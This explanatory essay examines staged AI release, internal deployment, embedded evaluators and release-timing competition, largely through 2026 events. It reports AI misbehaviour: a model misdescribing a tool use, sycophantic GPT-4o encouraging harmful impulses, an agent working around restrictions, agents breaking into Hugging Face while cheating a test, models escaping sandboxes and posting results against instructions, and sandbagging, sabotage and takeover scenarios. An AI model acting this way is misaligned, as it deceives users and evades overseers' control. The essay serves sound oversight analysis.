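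Models can generally recognise traditional tests as tests, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), and the method also reduces this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests.

OpenAI found that replaying old conversations would have exposed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before release. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. But replaying conversations can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and old conversations don't show what people will try once a model has new abilities.

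Replaying past conversations with a new model weakens the case for testing each new model on the public, but it depends on earlier wide releases. A developer that had served only vetted companies would have only those companies' conversations to replay. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations instead, with somewhat larger errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear) is the clearest case of a failure that limited tests missed and wide use exposed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

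Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also encouraged a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway on 24 and 25 April because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

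OpenAI's trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so running it with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The public release helped because people could complain about something OpenAI wasn't measuring. Limited testing had also produced a warning, which OpenAI overrode.

In its first explanation, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A broad release can also miss slow changes at first, because four days of public use can expose obvious flattery but not an emotional dependence that takes months to develop.

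Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had also learned that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

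Feedback from users can make a model less safe. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when developers train new models on the outputs users chose to keep from old ones, those choices act as a hidden reward that may conflict with safety training. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal caused trouble even though the company could see it.

### What have limited stages caught?

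In other cases, limited use was enough to reveal a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. Some of the company's staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

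OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to keep following instructions through long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

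A wide release would probably have revealed little more here. The failures were common enough on long tasks that a few employees ran into them, while a million short public chats might not have produced any.

OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. Its head of safety said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* adds that the model hid its actions more than GPT-6 did.

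The release of GPT-5.6 Sol is mixed evidence. After a limited preview, OpenAI released the model to the public alongside a new product, ChatGPT Work. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that users quickly hit their usage limits, struggled to find their chats in the redesigned app, and saw some multi-agent workflows get worse. Ordinary customers are much better placed to find such problems than a few selected partners.

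Two reports also claimed that Sol had irreversibly deleted users' data. An OpenAI employee said he had never seen anything like it, but the company's safety documentation already described a comparable case. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's testing had found this kind of failure, but it still happened after the public release.

### Can institutions adapt to a model they can't use?

Wide use may also teach the rest of society. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. They divide the measures into three kinds, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails:

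- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use less likely. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train employees to recognise false emails.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep misleading documents on its servers so that a thief learns less.

Society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it allows more time for this cycle and lets developers watch how people use a model on a small scale. But that time is limited because models with the same performance can soon become much cheaper to train. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same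 performance for a tenth of the price.

OpenAI says in its older essay that a gradual transition lets people and institutions "personally experience" the benefits and downsides of AI. On this view, restricting a model gives them time but not the experience they need to use it well.

Some kinds of adaptation can't begin until people have the model. A school can't learn how its pupils will use a chatbot until some of them have it. But other measures require only a warning. Backup power keeps a hospital running during an attack whether or not the attacker used AI, and two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread widely. Nobody can prepare specifically for a model they don't know exists, but its developer can publish test results, sample outputs and descriptions of incidents without releasing it.

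Many institutions could therefore adapt if a few of their staff had access and everyone else had good information, but information doesn't guarantee action. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. A public release may make a slow institution act, but it also exposes the institution to the harm before it has prepared.

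### Who bears the cost of learning?

When developers learn from public use, some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to an experiment, whereas clinical trials generally require participants' consent. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update, so most users couldn't have known that the model they were using had changed. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may never have used a chatbot.

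Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that an undiscovered problem will harm more people later, when the models are more capable and more people depend on them. This argument is persuasive when the developer can reverse the failure within days. A limited stage spares most bystanders, but not all. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a customer testing a new model at the time.

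Learning from wide use is harder to justify when failures cause severe harm, because finding a rare failure this way means letting it happen. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within 300,000 uses, but that many uses will also produce three such failures on average. That may be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a successful attack on a water system.

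The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, applies this objection to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait to build superintelligence until they know how to do it safely.

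OpenAI agrees with MIRI that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. They disagree about whether experience with weaker models will teach developers how to do this. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which leaves largely unanswered MIRI's worry that those lessons won't be enough.

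Developers may also learn the wrong lesson from incidents. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing what happened. But he argued that iteration works only if developers use it to find the underlying problem, and that repeatedly patching individual incidents leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's replay partly supports his concern, since it showed that the new safeguards caught many known incidents but did not show that the model had stopped looking for ways around its restrictions.

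Finally, a developer may widen access on schedule regardless of what it learns. In the post announcing Sol's limited preview, before the preview had produced any results, OpenAI said it planned a general release "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

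*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that commercial pressure also favors release. A company that holds back alone may fall behind. Developers sometimes give up a planned launch anyway, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders still don't know what test result would have been good enough for that launch to go ahead.

### What must a stage specify?

Before a stage begins, the developer should say what to measure, who will measure it, and what result would prevent the next stage. Otherwise the developer can treat almost any result as a reason to continue.

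The measurements should cover how many uses the stage must produce, which kinds of users must take part and how long it must last. They should also include benefits, since counting only failures will make every release look like a mistake. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for recording near misses as well. OpenAI's long-running model once issued a command that would have shut down other work, but the command timed out, so a developer that counted only actual damage would have learned nothing from it.

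Someone other than the developer should check the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards, with protocols for on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is a considerable improvement on self-assessment. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that any supervisor will depend on the laboratory for access and expertise, and that the people able to do this work have often worked for laboratories or will later do so.

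Deciding which result should stop a release is harder. Suppose a developer would accept a serious failure once in a million uses but not once in 100,000, and a release stage includes 300,000 independent uses. The table shows how often different rules would stop a model with each failure rate.

| Rule | Stops the unacceptable model (1 in 100,000) | Stops the acceptable model (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
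| Stop at the first failure | 95% | 26% |
| Stop at the second | 80% | 4% |
| Stop at the fourth | 35% | Under 0.1% |

The strictest rule would hold back the acceptable model about a quarter of the time, and the loosest would let the unacceptable one through about two-thirds of the time. With a million uses, stopping at the fourth failure would catch the unacceptable model 99% of the time and hold back the acceptable one only 2% of the time. More use makes the decision much more reliable, but only for failures mild enough that the developer can wait for four of them. For the worst harms, the rule has to be based on near misses and tests in sealed environments.

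Developers have not agreed on common rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question how to make developers' criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Crossing a capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards, as it did in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, but a developer also needs a rule for when those safeguards have failed.

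The rule doesn't have to be numerical. If OpenAI had decided before the GPT-4o trial to delay the launch until someone had investigated any doubts from expert testers, the update's popularity would not have been enough to justify releasing it.

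## Which risks remain when only public release is restricted?

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Selected partners got access in April, and the public got Fable 5 in June. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Restricting public release limits misuse by outsiders but does little about what the model, or an employee with access to it, might do inside the company.

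The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the public can use. The release delay that causes this gap varies in length, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

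The capability gap between a company's internal models and its public ones can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a company always keeps a new model to itself for three months. If its models start improving twice as fast, those three months contain as much progress as six months did before.

AI may already be speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers mostly used as an assistant.

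The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But the public could not use the newest models on which the estimate is based. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July, more than three months before METR's report.

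### What changes when only employees use a model?

Developers often give employees a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that an internal model may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Some of this is reasonable, because a company knows its employees and can log what they do, but knows little about millions of customers. However, a mistake or a malicious act can do more damage when the model has access to the company's training systems.

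Delaney and colleagues consider two sources of harm. A model might act on its own, for instance by deliberately doing badly on tests or interfering with the training of its successor. An employee might misuse the model, alter it or steal its weights. Sabotaged training could be especially serious because the effects may build up from one model to the next without anyone noticing.

### The argument against delaying only the release

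*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from around the end of June 2026 on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that well-meant delays may make the worst outcomes more likely. The essay is mainly concerned with an AI that takes control of the world, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a small group of people.

In one simplified picture, a company uses a model internally to build a better one, which it then releases. If the new model can't or won't take over, the company uses it internally to build the next, and so on. Any takeover would come after a public release, so it seems sensible to test each model and hold it back until it passes.

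The essay argues that this check comes too late, because the dangerous model's goals depend on the goals of the model that built it. It illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape human control. In it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Company and government leaders defer to the successor by December, although humanity doesn't die until 2030.

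A company could in theory refuse to release such a successor, but the author expects this to fail. The model might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Someone might also steal and release it, and competition would push the company to release something so useful.

Another premise is that everyone else will be slow to react if only the leading company and a few officials see how fast AI is improving. The remaining premises are that a large gap between internal and public models concentrates powerful AI in few hands, and that public access would let more people use it for safety research, better reasoning and coordination.

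One tentative conclusion is that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. A stronger proposal is that a company should release any model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for its own research.

The premise about goals is a good reason not to rely on a check before release, but it doesn't support releasing earlier. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on the day its staff got it, the model could still have helped build a successor, with the same effect on the successor's goals. Early release would help only if outsiders noticed a problem that the company had missed or ignored, and could make the company change course. The case for early release therefore depends mostly on the premises about preparation and power.

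The premise about power is also weaker for a hosted model than for open weights, because the company still controls access and can run the model with far more computing power than almost any customer could afford.

### What does the author concede?

The author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, but thinks the effect is unclear over the next one to five years and likely, though not certain, to be bad in the longer run. This conclusion depends partly on the author's view that Mythos-level models pose little risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who thinks the current risk is higher, or who cares most about the next few months, could accept much of the argument and still prefer a delay.

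One alternative in the essay is to keep defenders' models permanently far ahead of attackers'. According to the essay, this would take discipline and mean giving up large economic benefits. If a much stronger model later reached the public anyway, society would be less prepared for it than if public models had improved in small steps.

The author calls the effect on rivals' research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Other companies can use a released model to automate their own research, or distil it. Both would bring dangerous AI closer and narrow the leading developer's advantage. A developer could block requests for help with advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but this might also block some of the outside safety research that the author wants to encourage.

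Delaney and colleagues point out that the same effect gives companies a reason to keep such models to themselves. If so, the gap may widen most for the models the author is most worried about, regardless of the company's safety policy.

### Harm before release

In 2026, models under test or in internal use reached outside systems several times:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts.
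- Claude models got out of Anthropic test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered the real systems of outside organisations.
- An OpenAI model in internal use posted its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post them only on an internal channel.

None of these incidents required a public release. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but OpenAI was running it with reduced refusals for the test. Keeping Sol from the public for longer would not have prevented the attack.

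METR had warned about this kind of problem in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which says that tests before release don't catch a model misbehaving during training or internal use. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

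The incidents support the essay's concern about internal use, though they fall far short of a takeover. They also weaken the author's worry that making companies liable for harm would delay public release without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face did cause direct harm. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". If such suits succeed, companies will have a financial reason to be careful with internal use too.

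The proposal to release the most capable models before using them for AI research also looks riskier after these incidents. If OpenAI had released its long-running model first, customers, rather than a few employees under monitoring, would have discovered its tendency to work around restrictions. The author acknowledges that internal use may help a company assess a model, but would prefer that the first use be in a lower-stakes setting than AI research.

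### Does a delayed release slow development?

The author accepts that delaying release might be a step towards delaying internal use or development, and asks people who support it for this reason to say so. OpenAI's decisions in August show that a company can slow both release and development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

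OpenAI slowed its training because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The same worry had already led it to restrict a release, but that restriction did not cause the slowdown.

Anthropic's record gives less support to the idea that restricting release slows development. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, yet METR estimates that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Progress might have been faster still without the restriction. Withholding a model frees computing power for research but reduces the revenue that pays for more computing power, so it could either speed up or slow down development.

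A government could restrict internal use directly. The US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreigners on Anthropic's staff and, according to the essay, may have delayed internal use, though not development.

### Would the public understand more than selected outsiders?

The author believes that giving a model to a few outside partners misses most of the benefits of public release. Glasswing's members can test what Mythos Preview does with their code, but neither they nor the public can see what it does inside Anthropic. A customer who uses Fable 5 to plan a holiday learns almost nothing about automated AI research, and the public version has safeguards that an internal version may lack.

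METR learned more because it could see data on unreleased models and interview about 15 employees. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos. The difference may be smaller than that suggests, since Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) after adding newer unreleased models.

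METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

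Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable and close to the essay's own concession about rivals' research, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

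Public release may still draw more attention to the risks of AI, which is part of the author's case for it. But the Hugging Face attack also drew wide attention to them, and people learned of it through disclosures and investigations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, the month they signed the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

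Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-level access for METR in October, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which describes its role in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares the two arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
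|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they can examine | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models and records for four questions about whether models undermine human control |
| Talking to employees | As colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Employees OpenAI has approved, or others after involving OpenAI |
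| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the September pledge.

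Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For now, an assessor who doesn't know whom to ask could easily miss a problem that employees are already discussing.

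Anthropic's choice of Accenture as another evaluator raises a question about Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even a fully independent evaluator may have little effect if the company can ignore its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in development decisions.

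### What must a developer do before using its own model?

OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development also covers models it expects to reach the Critical level, according to its answer to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) survey. OpenAI had no Critical models in November 2025, but by August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

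In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused and then restored its long-running model, and had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since. This finding covered only one model with limited access, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, restricted network access and monitored more of its internal work. It kept many tasks paused until it upgraded the systems they ran on.

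State laws now cover some of these risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The essay lists both laws among the rules that may delay public release but doesn't mention these requirements.

The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are fairly weak. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. The states receive summaries of the risks without the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, protects certain employees who report dangers, which could be important when outsiders don't know that a model exists.

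## How does release breadth change competition?

A developer that holds back a finished model can lose a lot of sales, because each model stays competitive for only a few months. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If a model would sell well for six months before a better one replaced it on a date the developer couldn't change, the developer would lose a third of those sales by delaying release two months, and about 7% by delaying it 13 days, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon.

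The loss is smaller if customers keep buying the developer's older models in the meantime, and larger if they switch to a rival and stay there. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months, but that companies find it hard to switch once they have built a tool such as Claude Code into their work. However, Yeni Şafak reports that open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers may switch easily for cheap, routine work and less easily for other work.

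Withholding Mythos Preview did not obviously hurt Anthropic's sales. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when it kept the model from the public for nine weeks, and by only 45% in the third, when Fable 5 was on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the weak third quarter to unpopular Opus models, Fable's data retention and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic could wait partly because it had other strong models to sell. A company with only one good model would probably lose much more by withholding it.

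### What do developers gain by restricting access?

Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) argued that staggered releases also serve developers' commercial interests. A restricted model is harder to copy, uses less of the developer's scarce computing capacity, and gives the developer more power over companies that build applications on its models.

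The article also called exclusivity a powerful marketing tool. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on Anthropic's first list, and a few days later the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to signal "most powerful".

This kind of publicity can backfire. O'Brien reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Officials who believe that a company has built a weapon are more likely to restrict it, as they did in June.

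Computing power was scarce. Anthropic was limiting customers' use of Claude at busy times, and it priced Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6, which suggests that the model is expensive to run. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that some sceptics thought scarcity was the real reason for the limited release, while Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. But a company that was only short of capacity could have sold the model to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead gave its partners the first $100 million of usage for free. This may have been partly an investment, since partners would eventually pay the full price, according to *Mythical monster*, another Economist article.

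The Economist points to applications such as Cursor, a coding program that lets companies swap one developer's model for another's. If Cursor can't get the best model, its customers may move to the developer's own tool, such as Claude Code, and then find it harder to leave. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that developers might one day keep their best models for their own products, but predicts that this would eliminate most of their income from selling access to other software companies.

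Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all still sold their new public models to other software companies in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But OpenAI cut off Cursor that month after SpaceX, which also develops AI models, bought it. Tunguz says in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI cited breaches of contract. The dispute wasn't about dangerous capabilities, but a developer that selects its customers for safety reasons could also use that power against a competitor.

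### Does restriction stop distillation?

Withholding a model keeps rivals from distilling it, but they can still distil whatever else the developer sells. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba, which targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore protected only what it could do better than the Opus models.

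These are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3's performance comes from distillation.

Safeguards may now protect a public model from distillation almost as well as withholding it. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences harder to get past and turned to Opus 4.6. According to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the reasoning distillers could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. If these figures are right, distillation is a much weaker reason to withhold a model than it was in April.

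Copiers may respond to one company's safeguards by switching to its competitors' models. A person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to use (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say*, 2026).

### A race between two companies

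Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint without peer review, models two companies that are developing similar AI systems and must each decide when to release. Waiting makes a system better and less harmful, with diminishing returns. But it also postpones the income, and the first company to release gets a larger share of the market. A company that releases at time t earns

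e<sup>−rt</sup> × v(q(t)) × s

Here r is the rate at which the company discounts later income, q(t) is the quality of the system at time t, and v is what that quality is worth to customers. The market share s is α for the company that releases first and 1 − α for the second, or half each if they release together.

If both companies planned to wait for the most profitable moment, each could do better by releasing just before the other. Both therefore plan to release earlier and earlier, until being first is worth no more than being second. In Qi's example, r is 0.1, quality rises towards a maximum of 1 as 1 − e<sup>−t</sup>, and the first company gets 70% of the market. Both release at 0.38, although the best time for society is 2.64. (The units of time are arbitrary.)

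The table applies the same formulas to other market shares.

| Situation | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First company gets 90% of the market | 0.08 | 8% |
| First company gets 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| First company gets 60% | 0.72 | 51% |
| First company gets 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| Only one company | 2.40 | 91% |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 93% |

A company without rivals would wait until 2.40 even if it cared nothing about safety, because customers pay more for a better product. In this example, nearly all of the haste comes from the fear of being second. Each company would earn more than twice as much if both waited until 2.40, but neither can trust the other to wait.

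Qi concludes that public commitments can delay release if breaking them would be noticed and punished, and that otherwise they have no effect. A minimum quality standard can produce the best release date if the regulator sets it correctly. In the model, adding competitors makes every company release earlier. With a third company, and 70% of the market still going to the first to release, the release time falls to about 0.17. In practice, a third company might also reduce the first one's share, which would weaken this effect.

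Qi claims in the preprint that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse. If each company had to declare its model finished, stop developing it and then wait before release, Qi argues, companies would declare earlier to avoid falling behind competitors, and so release less finished models.

The formulas don't support this, because a fixed wait reduces the earnings of the first and second companies by the same proportion and so doesn't make being first more attractive. Both companies should finish at 0.38 as before and release the same model later. The wait would waste time if they couldn't improve the model during it, but it wouldn't lower the model's quality.

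A more basic limitation is that Qi assumes a better model is less harmful. This fits failures such as GPT-4o's flattery, which more work could have fixed before release, but not hacking ability, because a more capable model can also do more damage. For a dual-use capability, delaying release reduces the harm only if the developer improves the safeguards or defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

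Qi also considers staged release. A narrow first stage limits harm and reveals information about the risks, but the developer gives up market share during that stage. The greater the advantage of being first, the fewer and shorter the stages will be.

### When do rivals hold back too?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind. Qi treats the decision as direct confirmation of the model, and quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. But less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, apparently without assurance that its rivals would do the same.

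The table shows what its rivals did after the announcement on 7 April.

| Date in 2026 | Rival's action | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | OpenAI announces a hacking version of GPT-5.4 | That version, to vetted users |
| By June | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to the public | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public | The whole model for 13 days, at officials' request |
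| August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | No downloads, after a two-week delay |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Its strongest hacking abilities |
| 13 October | Google releases Gemini 4 Argon to the public | The whole model for 13 days, then its hacking abilities |

OpenAI matched the restriction on hacking within a week, and Google later adopted a similar one. Neither kept a general model from the public for close to two months because of its hacking abilities. Few customers need a model that writes exploits, and a developer has its own reasons to avoid blame for an attack, but withholding a general model affects all its customers. Rivals therefore seem most likely to match a restriction when they lose little by it or when the government asks for it.

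Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but that other measures to slow the development of the strongest models have to apply to the whole industry.

Qi's model also predicts that companies will release at about the same time, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November. However, companies may finish training on similar schedules, and OpenAI's date depended partly on its decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. The close timing is therefore weak evidence that they were racing to be first.

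Competition can affect a model's safeguards as well as its release date. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had updated Fable and Mythos to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Reducing mistaken refusals helps legitimate users. But customers don't see the attacks a filter prevents, so a company trying to please them could also loosen a filter that was working well.

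### Who gets the tools first?

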